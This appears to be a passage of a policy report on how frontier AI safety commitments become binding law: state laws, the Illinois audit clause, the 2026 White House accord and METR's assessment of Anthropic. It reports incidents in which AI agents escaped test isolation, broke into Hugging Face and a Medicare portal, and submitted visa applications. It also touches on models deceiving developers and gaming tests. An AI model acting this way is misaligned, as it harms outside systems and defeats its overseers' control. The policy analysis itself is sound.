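Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test to meet a release date. Under the 2023 pledges, it would have faced bad publicity. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue. But if the framework had promised only a brief and undemanding test, the company could run that test and release the model, probably without breaking the law. The binding norm is that a developer must have a safety policy, publish it and follow it, but the developer still largely decides whether the policy is good enough.

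The state penalties are also small, so they look weak as a purely financial deterrent. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. For one with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%, while the EU could fine the same company $300 million. A developer might still fear the lawsuit and the publicity more than the fine, particularly if it wants to go public.

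Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a violation or a specific danger of catastrophe, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who notices a problem may not be covered. A reporting channel also does little good if managers ignore the warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

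### The White House accord of September 2026

The federal government has stayed with pledges. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers can give national security agencies early access to their most capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a release. According to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, five Democratic senators were complaining by August that nobody could tell what standards the administration used to judge a model's risk to national security.

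On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title uses the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt that day in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

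- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this.

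The accord created no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. When a reporter asked why the public should trust them to do so, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Arthur Carter gave the Senate much the same assurance about auditors in 1933.

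The text leaves room for future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). By mid-October a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was at work and had told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

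The task force and the companies first agreed on dates for the accord on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The list names SpaceX where the September reports named xAI.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
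| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Dates make a broken promise easier to spot, which is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. The companies have also agreed to hire auditors a year before Illinois will require it. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, the last commitment is only an aim, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding. In the 38 months between the White House pledges by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and this accord, the norm became more detailed at the federal level but did not become binding.

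### The Senate bill blocked on the same day

A few hours before the White House released the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

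Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He argued that the bill gave too much authority to the new board and the department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating too hastily.

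One objection is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote. Josh Hawley, another Republican, supported mandatory pre-release testing in an article published the same day, and Cruz said he was working with the Republican majority leader and a Democrat on his own bill about catastrophic risk. But that morning Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the November election.

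Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really restrain themselves. He told reporters that the Senate should take up the matter after the election, or return to Washington sooner if an AI catastrophe happened before then. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

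### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August report that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A month before the break-in, another OpenAI agent had gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

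These events look like the triggers that hastened dam safety rules and audit regulation, but they came too late to explain the American state laws. California and New York had legislated in 2025, and the governor of Illinois had already signed that state's bill when news of the Hugging Face break-in arrived. The first binding rules came without a disaster, as they often did in the older professions.

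On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is probably the most serious attempt so far by an American authority to punish a frontier developer over safety, and a court ruling could show how far existing law already reaches. The break-in also seems to have prompted a bill. Settra's *The Framework Podcast* (2026), a policy newsletter, lists the AI Kill Switch Act among several safety bills from late July, introduced days after the incident. But introducing a bill is easy, and despite the timing, its sponsors might have acted anyway.

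The incidents' influence on the September accord is easier to see. Its signatories pledged to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such cases. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A separate incident prompted the federal task force's first action. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while being tested.

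The Medicare breach has had the clearest effect on planned law. Australia's government commissioned a rapid review, accepted all 18 of its recommendations, and announced on November 10 that it would impose mandatory duties on frontier developers. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six:

- keep security controls throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
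- submit models to independent evaluation;
- notify the government quickly of significant incidents;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- update these practices as standards change.

A new regulator would enforce the duties. The government expects to introduce the legislation in early 2027 and has not set the penalties, so the duties do not bind anyone yet.

Australia announced the duties about two months after it learned of the breach, but it had already done some of the preparation. In July it had set up an Office of AI to develop mandatory standards, initially focused on data centres and copyright. The breach seems to have made frontier model safety a higher priority on the government's existing agenda.

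Both incidents also exposed a possible gap in the American laws. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, a "critical safety incident" in Illinois generally involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. No such harm is required when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify, so the 72-hour deadline might not apply. A broader duty to report any significant incident, like the one in Australia's bill, would be more likely to cover the Medicare breach, depending on how the bill defines "significant".

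### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Some commitments have weakened. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause the development or release of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

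That argument has some force. A pause greatly hurts the company that makes it, and does little good if a competitor releases a similar model a few months later. But this supports binding every developer at once, which a company can't do alone. It also shows how little a voluntary promise is worth when keeping it hurts the company, since outsiders who had relied on Anthropic's commitment could only complain. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 1,000 people did so in November by signing its statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

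The state laws would not have prevented the change. Illinois will allow a large developer to rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and California already has the same rule. This at least stops a company from abandoning a commitment in private. None of the three states has passed a law specifying when developers must pause, so that decision is still left to the developers.

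### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could weaken the state laws or replace them with something stronger, because federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so California's remained in force. In 2026 the White House returned to the idea of pre-emption in a policy framework, which Sen. Mark Warner's office criticised for again threatening the states' power to regulate AI.

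Later proposals have offered federal duties in exchange. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, opens with a title on frontier AI governance, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center says it would require independent assessment. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of that month. When the Carnegie report appeared on November 10, California was still working out how to implement SB 53.

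Whether pre-emption would make the norm less binding depends on what Congress passes with it. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing a federal duty, frontier developers in the United States would return to voluntary pledges, with the EU's law as the main remaining constraint. The September draft would have removed the state laws but given the federal government the power to stop a release, which no state has. Illinois's law allows a developer to comply by meeting a federal law instead, if the state's emergency management agency has judged the two substantially equivalent.

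## Outside auditors for AI developers

From January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outsider each year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Companies that sell securities to the public have had to get outside audits of their accounts since the 1930s. Their auditors still missed some enormous frauds, so requiring an audit doesn't guarantee that it will constrain anyone.

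### What an audit needs

An auditor has to be able to find a serious problem and be willing to report it. Finding it takes agreed standards, access to the company's records and enough skill to understand them. Auditors' willingness to report it depends on their independence from the client and on liability, meaning they can lose money or their right to practise if they approve something they should have caught. Some authority also has to inspect the auditors, because outsiders can't see how carefully they worked.

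Accountants acquired these safeguards piecemeal, and public inspection came only after Enron.

| Requirement | Audits of US public companies | Safety audits of US frontier developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | A public board, the PCAOB, sets them | No settled way to measure the most severe risks |
| Access to records | A company that withholds records risks losing the clean opinion it needs | The developer decides; Illinois creates a legal right from 2028 |
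| Qualified auditors | Licensed accountants at registered firms | No compulsory licence, examination or registration yet |
| Independence | Federal rules bar auditors from owning the client's shares and from selling it many other services | Evaluators and developers agree their own terms; Illinois bans financial interests from 2028 |
| Liability | Investors can sue, and regulators can fine or suspend auditors | Illinois sets no penalty for a careless audit |
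| Inspection | The PCAOB inspects audit firms | No public body inspects the auditors yet |

The lack of standards is probably the hardest gap to fill, because a legislature can't do it by passing a law. An accountant can count the stock in a warehouse and compare it with the books. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no comparable check for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Developers don't make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. They publish scores on tests of a model's behaviour, but training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra works at the evaluator METR, so she has no obvious reason to understate what auditors can do.

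The United States has one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. It is entirely voluntary, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The Illinois audit clause

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI developers to retain an auditor every year. It applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

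The auditor checks whether the company complied with the rest of section 10, which requires it to publish and follow a framework, issue a transparency report with each new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The audit also covers the section's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The auditor doesn't need a licence or certificate, but it must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the clause doesn't expressly stop the auditor from also selling the developer consulting services, as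 Andersen did with Enron.

The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The developer can make it read sensitive documents on the company's premises and restrict copying or note-taking. In its report, the auditor must:

- state whether the developer substantially complied;
- describe and explain any material deviations;
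- assess the developer's internal controls in detail;
- set out its methods and any conflicts of interest;
- include the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally describe and justify what it removed. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too, so the attorney general may have to start enforcing the act from a redacted report. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports might not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

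A developer that skips the audit faces the act's ordinary fines. The act sets no fine for an unfavorable report, but the developer can be fined for breaking its framework, and the report would be useful evidence of that. An auditor who signs a careless report faces no penalty under the act. Someone harmed by a model might try to sue the auditor under existing law, which the act leaves intact, but would probably struggle to show that the auditor owed them a duty.

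### California, New York and the Assure Act

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Neither requires an outside audit.

California has instead begun by regulating auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars anyone not on it from carrying out covered audits from that date. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

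OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would set its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. The verification scheme in SB 813 is voluntary, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*.

Illinois will require audits but will not regulate the auditors. California will regulate auditors, but hiring one will be optional for frontier developers under its rules. The Illinois audits start a year before California must have its register of auditors.

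| State | Must frontier developers hire an auditor? | Rules on who may audit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, every year | Competence and no financial interest | January 1, 2028 |
| California (current law) | No | Registration for covered audits | January 1, 2029 |
| California (Assure Act bill) | Yes, with auditors inside the company | Auditors from outside the company | Not yet law |
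| New York | No | None | None |
| Virginia | No | A state commission is studying a licence | Possible bill in 2027 |

The Assure Act would add a requirement in California for third-party safety auditors in major AI companies. In an emergency, state officials could also stop a company from training a model, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that the bill would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

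The power to stop training could matter more than the audits. An annual report might describe a dangerous training run months after it ended. An auditor working inside the company could notice the run while it was under way and warn officials, who could then act. But the bill only became public on December 7, 2026, and in 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that included yearly audits. His term ends in January 2027, so a different governor will probably decide on this one.

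### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what a well-informed outsider can already do without a law. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build better models, their abilities could grow faster than a company can test them.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on staffing, computing power, AI use and unreleased models' test scores. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model. The access was unusually deep, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not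 freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

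The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. That is sensible if faster progress is dangerous, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial position. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that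 the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge how long the acceleration might last.

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from doubling its pace than the company itself believed.

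METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests METR's review may have contributed to the announcement, though Anthropic may have been planning it anyway.

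No authority could have made Anthropic respond. The company also faced no penalty after METR (2026) found in May that its February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to refuse the job.

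METR took no payment for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. The terms of METR's evaluations have varied. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

METR publicly faulted two of Anthropic's risk reports within six months, which is some evidence against the view that it is too close to the company to be useful. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to withhold some criticisms, and outsiders can't tell which ones it withheld.

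The Illinois law fixes part of this by giving the auditor a legal right to the evidence. But an Illinois auditor will have a narrower task than METR, which investigated how fast AI research was accelerating. The auditor will mainly check whether the company kept the commitments in its framework. The ban on misleading statements might let an auditor challenge wording like the August report's, but the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

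### Who could do the work

Few organisations have assessed a frontier developer from the inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three that work with the company: METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit, has also carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

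Labour doesn't look like the main obstacle. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work. Repeating this at six companies would take about three person-years, which a small team could finish in a few months. In another project, two people spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Money also seems available, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

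A full audit would need a wider range of skills, though, because METR's team studied one question, while a framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the security of the model itself. People who understand these subjects well enough have often worked at the frontier companies or have friends there, so a strict independence rule would rule out many of the best candidates. Auditors who hold these companies' secrets will also attract thieves. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

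No American law yet requires AI safety auditors to have any particular training or certificate. California's register could change that, but only if the state makes applicants prove their competence. Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

Accounting was much more established when Congress made audits compulsory than AI auditing is now. The CPA title was 37 years old, and most large listed companies already hired auditors. Hardly anyone has done the work that Illinois will require of AI auditors, and the state has given them eighteen months from the signing of its law to prepare.

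### Are audits the quickest route to binding norms?

The main argument for audits is that they can start now. Like other duties on companies, an audit requirement doesn't need a new profession first. A legislature only has to make a few companies open their records to a competent auditor, without deciding how safe a model should be. Developers have already accepted the principle, and those that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026.

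Audits would also make existing duties easier to enforce. California's attorney general is unlikely to discover a skipped test without an insider's help, but an auditor with access to the test records could find it in a routine check. Ziosi argues that California needs more capacity for this kind of checking.

The main objection is that an audit without outside standards shows only that a company followed its own plan. Suppose one developer promises ten safety tests and runs nine, while another promises two and runs both. The auditor would report a deviation at the first company and full compliance at the second, even though the first tested its model far more thoroughly. Developers would soon learn to promise less, and the public might take a clean report to mean that a model is safe.

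The Illinois law limits this only slightly, because the company decides what to promise on most of the ten subjects its framework must cover. The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for auditing in general but not for measuring catastrophic risk. An AI auditor that left out an important test could defend itself much as Price Waterhouse did after the McKesson & Robbins fraud, by pointing out that the test was not required.

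Audits are probably the quickest way to make developers keep their promises, but audits alone won't make those promises good enough. The lack of auditing standards isn't a strong reason to delay requiring them. Congress required financial audits before the profession had agreed which checks were essential, and auditors didn't have to verify inventories until six years later, after a fraud. Illinois could learn from its auditors sooner by comparing the methods they must describe in their reports, then requiring every developer to run the tests that found real problems.

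## Reasons AI norms could become binding faster or slower than older ones

California's frontier AI law took effect 29 months after the companies' first pledges, which is fast by the standards of the older professions. But a legislature can pass a law without changing what anyone does, as many states did with early licensing laws. An AI law changes conduct only if a developer runs a test, delays a release or reports an incident when it otherwise wouldn't have. Arguments about speed can concern either the passing of laws or changes in conduct.

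### A small number of companies

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so one official could read all their safety frameworks and notice when a company failed to publish something. Illinois's medical board, by contrast, had to find thousands of physicians before it could regulate them. Having so few companies mainly helps to change conduct, because monitoring them takes little work.

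Having few frontier developers may not make a law easier to pass. A few rich companies can agree on a lobbying position more easily than thousands of physicians could. A government may also hesitate to punish any of them severely, because shutting one down would leave customers with few alternatives, as Andersen's collapse left only four large accounting firms.

The advantage may also be temporary. If training gets cheaper, more companies will be able to build models as dangerous as today's. Some of them will have less than $500 million in revenue, so the heaviest duties in the state laws won't apply to them.

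### Courts and regulators that already exist

Illinois had to create its medical board before it could discipline physicians, but California's attorney general already had investigators and subpoena power when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, four months after the break-in.

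However, an existing office can enforce only the laws it has. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in. The state had an AI safety law in force but still had to look elsewhere for a way to punish the year's best-known AI incident.

SB 53 may apply to a less dramatic failure, such as not publishing a risk assessment. OpenAI had committed to publishing these assessments, including on the danger of losing control of a model, but in September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said the company had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has ruled on the accusation. But an outsider could make it just by looking for a document, which suggests that simple publication duties are fairly easy to enforce.

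Existing institutions clearly shorten the wait for a first lawsuit. They help less with deciding it, because courts have no accepted standard for judging whether a developer's safeguards were adequate.

### AI help with drafting and checking

AI can draft a bill in minutes, but drafting seldom delayed the older rules. Getting the votes usually took longer, as it has with Senator Warner's AI safety bill, and a drafting tool probably wouldn't speed that up much.

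AI could be more useful for checking compliance. A model could compare every promise in a developer's framework with the developer's test records and list any missing tests. A person could then confirm each gap, so the model's mistakes would do little harm. Using one model to judge whether another is hiding a dangerous ability would be much riskier, because nobody can yet show that such judgements are reliable. The regulator might also have to buy its checking model from a company it regulates.

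AI is speeding up AI development too. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, a regulator that doubled its speed would only keep pace.

### Recombinant DNA

In two other fields, rules followed within months of an alarm. The first was research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s some biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science* on July 26, 1974, asking colleagues to stop such research until they could assess the hazards. Researchers everywhere seem to have complied.

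About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes an evening session at which lawyers warned them about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. This made the scientists more determined to write the rules themselves. The next day they agreed, with four or five dissenters, that the work should continue with safeguards. The day after that, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, adopted their statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

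The NIH issued full guidelines on June 23, 1976, almost 23 months after Berg's letter. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. For some experiments, the guidelines also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

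The guidelines were not regulations, but the NIH paid for most of this research and could withhold its money. In December 1977, less than three and a half years after Berg's letter, it barred the Harvard professor Charles Thomas from spending his grant on recombinant DNA because he had missed a deadline to file a required agreement, according to the Harvard Crimson's *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977).

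In 1980 a UCLA professor used recombinant genes in experiments on patients in Israel and Italy without permission from his university or the NIH. The NIH withheld $162,283 and put conditions on his other grants. He appealed, arguing among other things that the university's review committee had been slow and lacked expertise. The Grant Appeals Board upheld the penalty in *GAB Decision 340* (1982).

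Private laboratories without federal grants could ignore the guidelines, but some local governments made them binding. In February 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines law for every laboratory in the city through its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their facilities. The ordinance passed 9–0, so the National Library of Medicine's history is wrong that no local proposal of the 1970s became law. Eight other cities and two states eventually passed similar laws, according to Cambridge Day.

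Congress did not pass a law regulating recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* reports that members introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978, and that enthusiasm for them cooled after scientists lobbied against them.

AI has no equivalent of the NIH, because private investors and customers pay for most frontier development. A government could refuse to buy from a developer that broke its rules, but the developer would keep its other customers.

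The episode is also poor evidence for relying on pledges. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, wrote that Asilomar's voluntary agreements were already "losing their hold" before he issued the guidelines only 16 months after the meeting. This happened even though the scientists had volunteered for the restrictions and had no product to sell.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Utility executives later told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that by April and May many of them had seen the need to help each other focus on safety. They admitted they had equated safety with obeying regulations. In December, nine months after the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect plants.

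In 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. By then, teams of about 20 people, many borrowed from other utilities, inspected every nuclear site every two years, and INPO graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president showed all the grades to the heads of the 26 utilities at a private meeting. An executive whose plant scored a 4 had to explain it there, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer charged more for plants with poor grades, and a utility that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance.

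INPO was set up much faster than it gained power. It had no inspection process until a few years after its founding. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC shut the plant on March 31, 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The NRC also imposed its largest fine ever on a utility (Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988)).

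Even then, INPO depended on the regulator. The oil spill commission says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Stello (1988) writes in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the NRC acted after confirming information in its own investigation.

INPO seems to have changed conduct. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, the average American reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six. INPO was responsible for only part of the improvement, since federal inspectors and insurers were also checking the plants. Safety was also profitable, because a plant that rarely shuts down sells more electricity, whereas an AI developer that delays a release to finish its tests usually loses money.

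Nuclear companies share liability as well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that if an accident causes more than $500 million of covered damage, every reactor owner helps pay the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with four reactors could owe $632 million for an accident at another company's plant. OpenAI has no similar obligation to pay for an accident caused by Google's models.

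But shared liability probably wasn't the main reason for founding INPO. In 1979 the charge was at most $5 million per reactor, and the claims from Three Mile Island never used up the ordinary insurance. Executives had more reason to fear that the public would turn against every nuclear plant. An AI catastrophe could turn the public against every developer too. But most utilities had their own territories, while AI developers compete for the same customers, so one developer may also benefit from another's disgrace.

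| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Berg's letter, July 1974 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | White House pledges, July 2023 |
| First new rules or inspection body | NIH interim rules, after 7 months | INPO, after 9 months | EU duties, after 24 months |
| Early use of force | Limits on a Harvard grant, after 40 months | Peach Bottom shutdown, after 8 years | California's lawsuit, after 39 months (undecided) |
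| Main source of pressure | Research funding | Regulator, insurer and other utilities | Fines and lawsuits |

### No settled way to show that a model is safe

The scientists at Asilomar couldn't measure their risks either. They classified the hazards largely by guesswork, and their restrictions covered the experiments that could have given them answers. They could still write rules, because they could require an airlock without knowing how dangerous an organism was. A legislature could likewise require developers to keep models off the open internet while testing the models' hacking skills, even if nobody agrees on how to measure the danger. The lack of a settled method for measuring AI risks is therefore a weak reason to expect no law.

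There is good reason to doubt that a law will make models safe. An inspector can see whether an airlock works, but it is harder to tell whether an AI system is contained. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated when they broke into Hugging Face. Once a company releases a model to the public, containment is no longer an option, and safety depends on how the model behaves, which developers don't know how to guarantee.

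Rules based on guesses can also be wrong. Fredrickson says that within six months the NIH guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was unlikely to cause an epidemic.

### The pacing problem

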